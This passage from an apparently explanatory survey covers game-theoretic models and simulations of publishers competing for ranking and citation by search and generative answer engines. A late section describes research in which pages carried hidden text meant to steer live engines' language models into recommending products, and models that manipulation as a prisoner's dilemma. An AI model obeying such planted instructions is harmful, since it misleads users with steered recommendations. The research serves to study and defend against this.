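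The blog and ErgoChair can keep overtaking each other because either can make its page slightly more relevant with a little more effort. Authors whose quality is fixed cannot do this. Competition over which subjects to cover might therefore reach an equilibrium even while competition over the wording of each page continues.

### Pages that serve several queries

In practice, a publisher usually wants a page to rank for more than one query. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) models a page as a limited amount of emphasis that its publisher divides among m queries. More emphasis on a query raises the page's score up to a peak p, after which the score falls, as it might for a page stuffed with keywords. Each of n publishers wants to rank first for as many queries as possible.

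When n publishers compete over m queries, and a page needs a share p of its emphasis to earn the top score for a query, a pure Nash equilibrium exists only if p is at most 1/(2m/n − 1), with the divisor rounded up to a whole number and never below 1. For example, if two chair makers compete over four queries, about back pain, tall people, small rooms and low prices, the divisor is 3. An equilibrium then exists only if a page needs at most a third of its emphasis to earn the top score for a query.

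The condition comes from counting first places, including ties. In an equilibrium, the top page for every query must be at the peak, or another publisher could beat it. No publisher can be the sole winner of two queries, because it could keep winning both with less emphasis and use the emphasis this frees to win a third. Each chair maker can therefore be the sole winner of at most one query, so the two must tie for first on at least two of the four. Each page then needs at least three first places, which is possible only if the peak emphasis for a query takes up no more than a third of the page.

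If there are at least as many publishers as queries, an equilibrium always exists, because every query can have its own specialist. But even when an equilibrium exists, publishers may never reach it. With two publishers, three queries and a peak at 1/2, they can keep making their best responses and cycle through the same strategies. The drawback for searchers, as Nachimovsky and colleagues point out, is that the top pages keep changing because of the ranking contest and not because anyone has something new to say.

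### Adding the engine's own pages

Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2025), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, keep the ordinary ranking rule but have the engine add a few fixed documents of its own to the set of pages, a method called corpus enrichment. These documents act like reserve prices in an auction, because a publisher must at least match them to rank first.

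Suppose the two chair makers compete for the same four queries, but now more emphasis always helps, so p is 1. One maker gives half its page to each of two queries, and its rival does the same for the other two. Without the engine's documents, either maker can keep its own queries with 0.01 of emphasis on each, since the rival ignores them, and use the remaining 0.98 to win a third. If the engine adds two documents that between them put 0.26 on every query, keeping two queries requires 0.52. The remaining 0.48 cannot match the rival's 0.50 on either of the other queries, so neither maker gains from changing its page.

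By the general theorem, the engine never needs to add more documents than there are publishers, however many queries they compete for. Ties between a publisher and the engine must go to the publisher. For publishers to reach the equilibrium by themselves, the peak must also be high enough, and a publisher with several equally good moves must choose the one that leaves the highest payoff for the worst-off of the rivals it hurts. Otherwise, best responses can still cycle.

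Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz show that these equilibria also serve searchers as well as possible, judged by the query with the worst top page. The engine can lose that benefit by setting the bar too high. In an example with two publishers and five queries, a slightly higher bar improves the top pages for four queries but leaves the fifth with no winning page from a publisher. The engine can also add fewer documents if it sets a different bar for each query. With four publishers and five queries, it then needs one document instead of three. But in some games this version serves searchers less well, and best responses may never settle.

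### Ranking for variety

An engine can also reward variety to try to stop publishers from copying one another. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) studies queries with several "aspects", such as price and comfort for an office chair. A publisher's payoff is the benefit its page adds for searchers, given the pages ranked above it.

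Reinman and colleagues first analyse xQuAD, an existing ranking method that favours pages covering aspects the higher results have neglected. In a simple example, half of searchers care about price and sit at 0 on a line, while the other half care about comfort and sit at 1. The best first page is at 0.5, where it serves both groups equally well. Neither group is then more neglected than the other, so 0.5 is also the best position for every later page. Reinman and colleagues prove that whenever the aspects are symmetric in this sense, every publisher's best choice is the same page, whatever the others do, so a method designed for variety produces identical pages. If three-quarters of searchers care about price, a contest between three publishers may have no equilibrium.

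Another existing method, xMMR, rewards a page for differing from the pages ranked above it. With two publishers, an equilibrium always exists and the pages differ, but with three there may be no equilibrium, even when the aspects are symmetric.

Reinman and colleagues propose filling each position with the page that adds the most benefit for searchers, given the pages already placed above it. They prove that at least one equilibrium always exists under this rule if a page's benefit increases as the page moves up the list and does not depend on the pages below it. For example, suppose three-quarters of searchers care about price (0), the rest care about comfort (1), and benefit means coverage. The first page goes to 0.25, the average of what searchers want. This serves the comfort group poorly, so the second page goes to 0.75.

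With symmetric aspects, the coverage version of the new rule still makes every page identical, while a version based on novelty guarantees that all pages differ. Publishers reached an equilibrium in every simulation of both versions. But variety may make the results worse for searchers, because a page can outrank a more relevant one by being less like the pages above it.

The proof also relies on a fixed order for breaking ties, which could reflect how authoritative each site is. In the equilibrium that Reinman and colleagues construct, the pages rank in exactly that order. The favoured publisher takes the best position, and the others have to adapt to it. The model also lets publishers write anything without penalty, so it understates what a design blog would give up by changing an essay on the history of chairs that it wants to keep.

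## Does an equilibrium exist when the engine writes the answer?

When an engine writes an answer, publishers' edits also change that answer, so publishers no longer compete to match a fixed query. Dekel and colleagues extended the publishers' game to this case and found that fewer of its guarantees hold.

### A target that moves

In their model, pages, questions and answers are all points in a space with p dimensions. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two points is the squared distance divided by p, so it never exceeds 1. When somebody asks a question, the engine takes the k pages closest to it, out of n, and writes

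answer = α × (average of those k pages) + (1 − α) × z.

Here z is the engine's prior, the answer its language model would give from memory. The weight α is how much the pages count, from 0, where the engine ignores them, to 1, where it uses only the pages.

An attribution rule then divides one unit of exposure among the n publishers. Dekel and colleagues study the same three rules as in the game over links (winner-takes-all, softmax with sharpness β, and linear), but measure each page's distance from the answer instead of the query. For n publishers, the linear rule gives each one

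1/n + m × (average distance of the other pages − distance of its own page),

where the slope m can be at most 1/n. As before, publishers pay λ times the distance they drift from their initial documents. If α is 0 and z coincides with the question, the two games are the same.

The publishers' welfare is the sum of their payoffs. The users' welfare combines answer relevance and citation relevance. Answer relevance is 1 minus the distance between the question and the answer. Citation relevance is 1 minus the distance between the answer and a cited page, averaged over the pages in proportion to their exposure. Citation relevance measures whether a reader who follows a citation finds a page about what the answer said. A designer can weight the two parts differently. For example, a medical engine might give more weight to citation relevance.

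Rewriting a page to match the engine's answer can move the answer. In the example of the design blog and ErgoChair, their initial documents are at 0 and 0.4, the question is at 1, and λ is 0.6. Suppose the engine's prior is also at 1 and α is 0.5. The two pages average 0.2, so the answer is at 0.6. If ErgoChair rewrites its page to match the answer at 0.6, the average rises to 0.3 and the answer moves to 0.65. ErgoChair's page is then 0.05 away from the answer, and the blog is further from the answer than before although it changed nothing.

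### Two publishers

With two publishers whose pages both feed the answer, a little algebra gets rid of the moving target. Call the pages x₁ and x₂ and the answer y. What matters for exposure is how much closer one page is to the answer than the other:

(x₂ − y)² − (x₁ − y)² = (x₂ − x₁)(x₁ + x₂ − 2y).

Since y = α(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (1 − α)z, the last bracket equals (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 2z). Substituting this gives

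(x₂ − y)² − (x₁ − y)² = (1 − α) × [(x₂ − z)² − (x₁ − z)²].

So competing to be close to the answer means competing to be close to the engine's prior, with the differences shrunk by a factor of 1 − α.

Under winner-takes-all, the page closer to the prior wins for any α below 1, however small the difference, so the blog and ErgoChair have the same endless race they had over links. Under softmax, shrinking the difference has the same effect as lowering β to β(1 − α), which makes the rule less sensitive to differences between the pages.

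Under the linear rule with m = 1/2, each publisher chooses the page x that minimizes

(1 − α)(1 − x)²/2 + 0.6(x − x₀)²,

where x₀ is its initial document. Setting the slope to zero gives x = (1 − α + 1.2x₀)/(2.2 − α). The table shows where this leaves everyone.

| Weight of the pages (α) | Blog | ErgoChair | Answer | Answer relevance | Citation relevance | Publishers' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
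| 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At α = 1, the answer is the midpoint between the two pages, so both are always equally far from it. Editing a page takes effort and gains its publisher nothing, so neither publisher moves. This outcome is stable and leaves the publishers as well off as they can be. The citations also match the answer well, but the answer serves Alice poorly. She asked for the best office chair and gets something halfway between a product page and an essay on the history of chairs.

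### Three or more publishers

Under winner-takes-all, adding a third publisher makes a new strategy possible, which is to move halfway between two rivals. Suppose three publishers have initial documents at 0.5, λ is 1, and the answer is the average of their pages, which are now at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The publisher at 0.5 moves to 0.65, halfway between its rivals. The new average is also 0.65, so that publisher's page matches the answer and gets all the exposure. The publisher at 0.6 then moves to 0.675, halfway between the other two, and gets all the exposure instead.

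Dekel and colleagues prove that this editing can go on forever. The edits shrink until the three pages are almost identical, but each edit still raises its author's payoff by at least 0.96, so a rule that excludes small payoff gains would not stop the editing.

For these three publishers, staying at 0.5 would have been an equilibrium, because none could have gained by leaving. Other games have no equilibrium, such as one with five publishers, one starting at 1 and four at 0, with α = 1 and λ = 0.9. If all five published the same page, each would get a fifth of the exposure. The four that start at 0 would accept that only if the page were below 0.47, and the one that starts at 1 only if it were above 0.53, so no shared page would suit all five. If the pages differ, at least one publisher can gain, either by moving slightly closer to the answer or by moving to the average of the other pages.

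Softmax removes the jumps in exposure but does not produce a potential game. With two publishers, one's gain in exposure is the other's loss, so the effect of the blog's position on ErgoChair's incentive to move is equal and opposite to the effect of ErgoChair's position on the blog's incentive. In a potential game the two effects must be the same, which is possible here only if both are zero. They are zero under the linear rule but generally not under softmax.

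When β is high, publishers can also keep moving in a cycle. Suppose a shop that started at 1 has moved to 0.4 to be nearer two blogs, which are still at their starting point of 0. Let λ = 0.6, and let the answer be the average of all three pages. The average is still closer to the blogs, so they get most of the exposure, and the shop returns to 1 to avoid the penalty for drifting. This raises the answer to 0.33, so one blog moves to 0.4 and gets most of the exposure. The shop then moves back to 0.4 to share it. The blog at 0.4 could also share most of the exposure by joining the other blog at 0, so it returns there to avoid the drift penalty, and the cycle can start again. With these numbers, every move benefits the publisher making it if β is above about 5.3.

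In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) model creators who choose how much effort to make and benefit from one another's work. Here too, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist under either winner-takes-all or proportional sharing, but a rule that rewards each creator with a preset share of its own quality guarantees one.

The linear rule does produce a potential game for any number of publishers, provided that every page feeds the answer. Dekel and colleagues give the function that tracks everybody's gains:

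potential = −(1 − α)m × (sum of distances between pages and the prior)
− [αm(n − 2)/(n(n − 1))] × (sum of distances between pairs of pages)
− λ × (sum of distances between pages and their initial documents).

Publishers must therefore eventually stop rewriting, as they do under the linear rule for links. The function's three terms correspond to pulls on each page towards the engine's prior, the other pages and its own initial document. The pull between pages is zero when n is 2, so it never affected the blog or ErgoChair.

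It matters a good deal when there are more publishers. If a review site joins with an initial document at 0.8, and α is 1 and m is 1/3, the three publishers settle at 0.09, 0.40 and 0.71. The review site started with the most relevant page but moved away from the question, because exposure goes to pages that resemble the average. The question no longer appears in the formula, since the engine reads every page and has no memory of its own to add.

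### When the engine reads only some of the pages

An engine that searches the web can read only a small part of it, so k is usually far below n. ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question in Chen and Koudas's data. The case where k equals n fits a subject that only a handful of pages cover, or an engine with a fixed list of sources.

Publishers also compete to be selected when the engine reads only some of the pages. Suppose it reads two pages out of three, with a shop at the question (1) and two blogs that start at 0. At α = 1, the answer lies halfway between the shop and the nearer blog, so under winner-takes-all those two split the exposure and the other blog gets nothing. The excluded blog can take its rival's place by moving slightly ahead of it. If λ is 0.6, the blogs keep overtaking each other until they reach about 0.91, where half the exposure no longer makes up for the penalty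 for moving that far. One blog then returns to 0, and the race starts again. Dekel and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium whenever λ is above 1/3.

The linear rule no longer guarantees an equilibrium either. Only pages that the engine reads can move its answer. If the publisher of a read page moves the answer towards an unread page, the unread page gains exposure at the expense of the others. The two publishers' positions therefore affect each other's incentives with opposite signs. With three pages, two of them read, and m = 1/3, the effects are −1/6 and +1/3, so no single function can track both publishers' gains.

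Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the question and all three initial documents are at 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1, and drifting is barely penalized. The publishers can repeat a cycle of eight edits that moves their pages widely along the line, and each edit raises the payoff of the publisher who makes it by at least 0.0066. In this example too, staying at 0.5 would be an equilibrium. The guarantee that fails is therefore that publishers will reach an equilibrium, and its failure does not show that none exists.

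### What the simulations found

Worst cases are a poor guide to how often publishers get stuck in a cycle, so Dekel and colleagues also simulated the game. Five publishers started from random pages in two dimensions, with a random question and λ = 0.5. At each step, the program picked one publisher who could gain from an edit and made that publisher's best edit from a fixed list of directions and step sizes. A run counted as settled if, within 1,000 steps, it reached a point where no publisher could gain more than a millionth. They ran each setting 500 times, with β = 1 for softmax and the steepest possible slope for the linear rule.

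When every page fed the answer, all the softmax and linear runs settled at every value of α, but most winner-takes-all runs never did. Giving the pages more weight did not make the runs settle more slowly. When the engine read only some of the pages, fewer softmax and linear runs settled, and the share that settled rose with k, reaching 100% at k = 5.

Softmax always settled at k = n, but this result deserves some caution because β was only 1. At that value, a page exactly on the answer gets only 2.7 times the exposure of a page as far away as possible. Dekel and colleagues tried values up to 2 and still saw no failures to settle, but the cycle between the shop and the two blogs occurs only when β is above 5.

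The welfare results under the softmax and linear rules follow the pattern in the two-publisher table. As α rose, publishers drifted less and citations matched the answers better, but the answers became less relevant to the question. This loss of relevance depends heavily on the engine's prior, which the simulation set to a random point centred on the true question. If an engine's memory is right on average, relying more on publishers will make its answers worse. For a product launched last week, though, the engine has no useful memory and must rely on the pages.

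Answers also became less relevant as the engine read more pages, because the added pages were further from the question. Going from one page to two improved relevance, though, perhaps because the errors of two pages close to the question partly cancel.

Winner-takes-all almost never settled, but users did surprisingly well under it. When every page fed the answer, it gave more relevant answers and citations than softmax or the linear rule, except at α = 1, where its answers were the least relevant. When the engine used only some of the pages and no memory of its own, winner-takes-all still gave the most relevant citations, but in most of the settings tested its answers were clearly better only if the engine read one or two pages. A publisher gets nothing under this rule unless it beats everyone, so publishers wrote much closer to the target. This left their combined payoff far lower than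 under the other two rules.

Part of this advantage may arise because the model has no penalty for rewriting. A publisher's payoff falls with the distance between its page and its initial document, but not with the number of edits. A publisher that edits its page 200 times and ends up where it began therefore incurs no more penalty than one that never edited it. If each edit reduced the payoff, endless rewriting would leave publishers worse off and some would stop, which could also remove the pressure that benefits users.

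### Which rule is best

A designer who cares about publishers' welfare, answer relevance and citation relevance has to weight them. Dekel and colleagues drew a triangular map in which each point stands for one set of weights, and its colour shows which combination of rule and k had the highest weighted total in the simulations.

Winner-takes-all is best when publishers' welfare counts for little, softmax when it counts for a lot, and the linear rule when the weights are more even. The best k rises as publishers' welfare gets more weight relative to relevance. A company that cared only about its users would therefore choose winner-takes-all and read few pages, which is about the least stable combination.

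The borders on this map are less certain than the regions, because the map includes softmax only with β = 1. In the sensitivity tests, raising β made citations more relevant and left publishers worse off. In the link model, a softmax with a higher β also served searchers better than winner-takes-all, so it would presumably replace winner-takes-all in some parts of this map.

The differences between the rules may also shrink in a realistic space, because language models represent texts with hundreds of dimensions and the simulations used very few. When Dekel and colleagues added dimensions, the order of the rules stayed the same but the gaps between winner-takes-all and the other two narrowed. Their distance measure could be responsible. Two random points are 1/6 apart on average in both two and 768 dimensions, but the standard deviation falls from 0.14 to 0.007. With β = 1, nearly every random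 page in 768 dimensions would get the same exposure. Real pages are not random points, so nobody knows which rule would perform best with that many dimensions.

### Averages, truth and the publisher's aims

An engine that literally averaged its sources would get many things wrong. If one page gives a chair's weight limit as 120 kg and another gives 160 kg, the average is 140 kg, which neither page supports. A language model would more likely pick one figure or report both. The strategy of jumping to the average of one's rivals assumes that the engine does average. Something like it may still work, since Ma and colleagues found that AI Overviews favour pages that resemble one another, but that finding could equally reflect the model's bias towards predictable text.

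The model also lets a page earn exposure even if the engine doesn't read it, as long as the page is close to the answer. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had returned. Giving unread pages no exposure would change the proof about the linear rule when k is below n, but it would do little to stabilize the contest, because a publisher would then lose all its exposure when its page dropped from the last rank the engine reads to the next one.

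Publishers in this game want to be cited and don't care what the answer says, but ErgoChair wants the answer to recommend its chair and would give up a citation for that. A publisher that values having its claims repeated has a reason to pull the answer towards its own page even when this earns no extra exposure. That reason is strongest when α is high, which is where the linear rule predicts the least editing. The result at α = 1 in the two-publisher table is therefore a poor guide to how advertisers would behave.

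The model also has no notion of truth. Publishers are deterred from changing their documents only by λ, the penalty for departing from the initial version, which may be false. ErgoChair would incur the same penalty for adding a real lumbar-support measurement as for inventing one, and a publisher whose initial document was false would be penalized for correcting it. Both users' measures concern relevance, so an answer full of relevant but invented claims would score perfectly.

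*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a shopping assistant that asks several platforms for a product, where each platform can overstate how well its product fits without penalty. If the assistant takes the descriptions at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect fit. The assistant can then only choose at random. With three products whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its user gets 0.6 on average instead of 0.9. The paper does not show that platforms would reach this equilibrium, but it shows that an assistant can, under some conditions, limit the loss by learning from past purchases how much each platform exaggerates.

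### What publishers can see

Publishers in Dekel and colleagues' game know the attribution rule, the answer and the effect of every edit before they make it, whereas real publishers have to guess. Less informed publishers might be more likely to reach an equilibrium, because they won't make profitable edits they can't see, but Dekel and colleagues leave this question open.

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation suggesting that they might, without much benefit to anyone else. A language model acting for users chose which of 100 websites to consult, using only a short profile that each site had submitted. Ten of the sites could use their own past results to rewrite their profiles, but they couldn't see their rivals or the selection rule. The requests came from real search traffic covering 60 active days.

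The ten sites got 48.6% more exposure than when nobody rewrote anything. The quality of the websites that the user's model selected fell by 1.25 points. The profiles barely changed in the last 20 days, and Guo and colleagues call the result an approximate rewriting equilibrium.

This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. All ten sites used the same updating procedure, which could stop producing changes even if a better profile existed. The underlying documents were also fixed, so the sites could improve only how they described themselves. Still, the experiment shows that publishers can stop rewriting without reaching a good outcome.

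### Other questions, other engines

The game has only one question, but publishers usually write one page to answer many. In models of ranked links, this can prevent an equilibrium even when the target is fixed. Letting the answer to each question change as well seems unlikely to help, although no one has proved what happens.

It also has one engine, which commits to a rule and never reacts. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) treats the engine as a player that meets the same publishers repeatedly and sees only part of what they do. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models several engines that draw on the same publishers. Each takes too much, because an engine that takes less bears the full loss itself but shares the benefit with its competitors.

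The number of publishers is fixed too, and all of them want the engine to use their pages. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, instead assume that the AI competes with producers for readers. Producers sell content, and each reader either buys from one producer or uses a free AI summary. Each producer divides limited space between information that everyone values, such as whether a chair is durable, and information for readers with particular tastes.

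The outcome depends on the AI's reliability, which is the probability that its summary is correct rather than noise. Suppose there are four producers, and readers care as much about the shared information as about their own interests. Liu and Zhu's formulas then imply that an AI with reliability below 0.37 changes nothing. Between 0.37 and 0.61, it forces producers to cut their prices but takes no readers. Above 0.61, it takes the readers least well matched to any producer. Producers no longer need to appeal to those readers, so they write more for the ones who remain, and the share of shared information falls from 55% towards 50%.

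The change in this example is modest, but it runs opposite to the pull towards the answer in Dekel and colleagues' game. Which force is stronger probably depends on how a publisher earns money. A chair maker gains when an AI answer draws on its page, while a newspaper that depends on subscriptions may lose a reader. The newspapers that Zhao and Berman studied added interactive features after ChatGPT's release and look more like Liu and Zhu's producers.

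Liu and Zhu also consider an AI whose reliability depends on how much shared information the producers publish. Producers then have another reason to publish less of it, because this makes the AI, their free competitor, less reliable. They may start cutting back before they lose any readers, as soon as the AI is good enough to hold down their prices.

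## What happens when publishers adapt round after round?

The equilibrium theorems treat pages as points in a space. Researchers have also run the contest with real text, first with students writing the pages and later with language models. Most of these writers see only the competing pages and their ranking, as a real publisher would.

### Students who copied the winner

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran the first of these contests over eight rounds with 52 students on an information retrieval course (*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, 2017). For each of 31 queries, five students (six in one case) wrote pages of up to 150 words, and a secret algorithm ranked the pages. The students then saw the ranking and everyone's text, and edited their own pages for the next round. High ranks earned credit towards the course grade.

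Losing pages became more like winning ones. The researchers tracked pages that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won, measuring features such as how many of the query's words a page contained and how varied its vocabulary was. Pages moved closer to the winners on a feature whether they started above or below them. Students who had just won tended to leave their pages unchanged. The winner still changed often, and most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row.

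Copying makes sense for an author who does not know the ranking rule. Suppose a page scores highest when it mentions back pain some ideal number of times, and its score drops as it moves away from that number in either direction. Three chair pages mention it two, six and nine times, and the page with six wins. The ideal number must be from three to eight. The author with two mentions moves to three, the nearest number that could be ideal, and the author with nine moves to eight. The winner stays at six, which may already be ideal.

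Raifer and colleagues prove that these moves minimize each author's worst-case regret, which is the most that author could lose by not knowing the true rule. The proof assumes that the other authors play the same way, that small edits take almost no effort, and that each feature has a single ideal value. The contest's algorithm was more complicated than that, but the students didn't know it and behaved much as the theory predicts.

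Publishers who copy the top-ranked page will also copy its faults. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021) ran 240 five-round contests with 100 students. In most of them, they either planted a page at the top regardless of its score or secretly biased the ranking. For the query "barbados", where the searcher wanted the island's history, one planted page was about pirates. When the planted pages were off topic, the students' own pages became much less relevant. In contests without interference, the relevance of students' pages changed little from the first round to the last.

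Planted pages that averaged 30 words led students to shorten theirs. Other planted pages avoided the query's own words, for example by calling Barbados "Bimshire". Students then dropped those words too, although they knew that search engines look for them. They started restoring the words in the last round or two, probably because their pages had slipped in the ranking. Publishers can therefore abandon a copied strategy when it stops working, at least if the ranking rule gives them a reason to.

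A GEO firm that studies the page ChatGPT cites is in the same position as these students. If ChatGPT cited a rival's listicle because it was on a well-known site, ErgoChair may copy the listicle's table of measurements, even though the table had nothing to do with the citation.

### Language models as authors

Contests between students are slow, and researchers have to recruit a new class for every ranking rule they test. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) built *CSP*, a simulator in which language models write the pages. The team later published what appears to be the same platform under the name LEMSS. In each contest, four or five copies of one small model, such as Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 queries. Each copy had a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

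The AI authors copied winners too, and their pages were more alike than those in a comparable contest between students. The difference in outright duplication was small at first. After seven rounds, four students had an average of 3.8 distinct pages between them, while four copies of Llama had 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. After 30 rounds, five copies of Gemma had only about 2.5 distinct pages between them. The AI authors also made smaller and smaller edits, until their pages hardly changed between rounds.

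Some of this sameness may come from using copies of one model. In the student contest, the most successful author for a query won 2.62 times as many rounds as chance would give, compared with 1.4 times among the AI authors, who were presumably too similar for one to dominate. But identical authors can't fully explain it. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, 2025) point out that researchers have seen authors imitate winners in contests between humans, between AI authors and between the two. They also found that an AI author is worse at raising its page when the ranker uses a different language model from its own. That gives publishers a reason to write with the engine's model, which could make their pages even more alike.

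Mordo and colleagues tried three ranking functions and found that the choice made almost no difference to how the contest developed, while the choice of language model made a large one. This finding does not contradict the equilibrium theorems, in which the engine's rule can decide whether publishers settle. The theorems are about how an engine divides exposure once it has scored the pages, and the simulation does not test this because its three functions differ in how they score a page's relevance.

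In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win ranking competitions. They showed a model pairs of pages, one ranked first and one ranked last, and adjusted it to be more likely to produce text like the first. They then tested the trained models in LEMSS. The best one, built on a small Mistral model, won 60% of rounds against four other models that had not been trained this way. The most successful of those rivals won 11%. By chance, each of the five would win 20%.

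That author had learned from simulated contests. A version that learned only from rankings of edited pages, without competitors, won just 29%. The researchers conclude that an author has to learn both what ranks highly and how its rivals respond. More data may also explain part of the gap, because simulated contests provide a training pair every round, while the other version gets only one per query.

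The trained author's lead in relevance was clearest at the start. By round 30 it had lost much of that lead, as the untrained authors moved towards similar, highly relevant pages. When several trained authors competed, the pages in each contest became more alike. The advantage also depended on the ranking function. The best author won only 27–29% of rounds under functions it had not trained on. A version trained on a different function won 44–58% after a switch, so some of these skills carry over.

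### CHASE: 20 rounds against a fixed AI ranker

In those simulations, conventional search functions ranked the pages. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used a language model instead, which is closer to how an answer engine chooses among its sources. They took pages from C-SEO Bench in six domains, with 20 queries per domain and five to ten pages per query. Their simulation repeats the following steps for 20 rounds:

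1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times, in a different order each time, and the simulation averages the ranks.
2. A simple classifier compares the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, headings and statistics. It selects the five features that best separate the two groups.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites some of the losing pages to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to keep the facts. A losing page has about a 29% chance of a rewrite in each round, so a page that never wins goes through about six.
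4. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the pages from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Using a separate model for each job reduces the risk that the judge will favour its own writing. The researchers ran the main simulation with five random seeds. They also checked, with three seeds, that rank is a fair stand-in for being cited. When Gemini wrote an answer from the pages, a page it cited had ranked above a page it didn't cite about 85% of the time.

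The main measure is the rank correlation between how closely a page matches the winners' features and the judge's rating of its quality. A positive value means that pages that look like winners also tend to be rated higher.

| Domain | Link to quality, start | Link to quality, round 20 | Average quality, start | Average quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
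| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The link between the winning features and page quality weakened in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Quality itself rose in retail, fell noticeably only in books, and changed by less than a tenth of a point elsewhere. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because the winning features became a poorer guide to quality once publishers were all optimizing for them. They were a weak guide from the start, since even the strongest initial link, 0.202 for web questions, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the pages' quality ranks.

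Two control experiments test whether imitating the top-ranked pages caused the change. In the first, the ranking continued but nobody rewrote any pages. Gao and colleagues report that the pages' similarity to one another stayed the same, which is expected because their text didn't change. This result provides no evidence about the link to quality.

In the second, more useful control, GPT-5.4-mini again rewrote pages, but towards randomly chosen targets and with three seeds per domain instead of five. The link to quality changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main simulation. This suggests that rewriting pages towards the winners' features weakens the link more than rewriting alone does.

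The comparison is noisy, however. Before anyone had rewritten a page, the link in debate was 0.009 in the control and 0.104 in the main simulation, a gap larger than the fall the control is meant to explain. Another debate run, with a slightly different rule for choosing which pages to rewrite, started at 0.050. The decline was also uneven. In news, the link was higher at round 15 than at the start, and in retail it was lowest at round 5. The fall in all six domains is better evidence than the size of the change in any one. If each domain were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall only about one time in 64.

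CHASE cannot show that publishers would chase the winning features, because the simulation makes them do so. Its publishers also get a less noisy signal than real ones, and its ranker never adapts to them. Other researchers have run a five-round citation contest in which the engine adapts too.

An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4% of them, despite the instruction to keep the facts. If each rewrite carries that risk and nobody removes earlier inventions, nearly a fifth of the pages that go through six rewrites will contain invented content.

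### Whether pages settle and become alike

The simulations with AI authors are the best evidence that publishers eventually stop rewriting. The student contests lasted eight rounds at most, and CHASE requires rewrites until it ends, so neither can show whether publishers would stop on their own. But as with the rewritten website profiles, an AI author may stop editing even when a better page exists.

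The experiments disagree on whether pages become more alike. Pages in the CSP simulations grew steadily more similar, while in CHASE their average similarity changed by no more than 0.014 in any domain, on a scale where 1 means identical. The difference probably comes from what the authors could see and write. In CSP, the authors for a query all start from the same page and can read the winner's text, so they can copy whole sentences. In CHASE, GPT-5.4-mini is given only the page it is rewriting and a few target numbers, and it has to keep that page's facts. CHASE's similarity measure also mostly reflects what a text is about, so pages about two different chairs could both gain headings and bullet points without scoring as much more similar.

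Real publishers fall somewhere in between. ErgoChair can read its rival's listicle, but it still has to sell its own chair. Formats may therefore spread faster than facts, as they did when listicles took over the Chinese promotional network.

None of the experiments found a general collapse in quality, except when researchers themselves put a bad page at the top. But the experiments did not measure dishonesty. In CSP, crowd workers labelled each page valid, keyword-stuffed or spam, and a page with a false lumbar-support measurement could easily count as valid. The judge in CHASE was given only the query and the page, so it had no product data to check claims against.

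### The prisoner's dilemma of manipulation

Publishers may all end up worse off if they all try to manipulate answer engines. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed this on two live engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published pages for four fictitious competing products and varied how many pages contained text meant to steer the engine's language model. An honest page could get more recommendations by adding such text, however many rivals had already done so. But as more pages added it, all the products ended up with fewer recommendations than when every page was honest. This was partly because Claude 3 Opus, the model they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when given several manipulative pages.

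The result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers told the engines to search their own website, so the pages did not have to compete to be found. Most of the manipulation consisted of instructions to the model, which ordinary GEO does not need. Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections, but the incentives do not depend on any particular trick.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models manipulation as a game between two publishers who share a market worth 1. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one publisher succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its size because people trust the answers less. If neither succeeds, they split the full market.

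With p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4 (numbers chosen for illustration), Hu's formulas give these payoffs, with ErgoChair's first:

| | Rival refrains | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **ErgoChair refrains** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.70 |
| **ErgoChair manipulates** | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |

ErgoChair earns more by manipulating whether its rival manipulates (0.375 instead of 0.25) or not (0.70 instead of 0.50). The same is true for the rival, so both manipulate and get 0.375, although both would get 0.50 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The contest between two self-praising listicles had the same structure, but the only loss there was the cost of producing them, whereas here the people asking the questions also get worse answers.

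### When restraint can last

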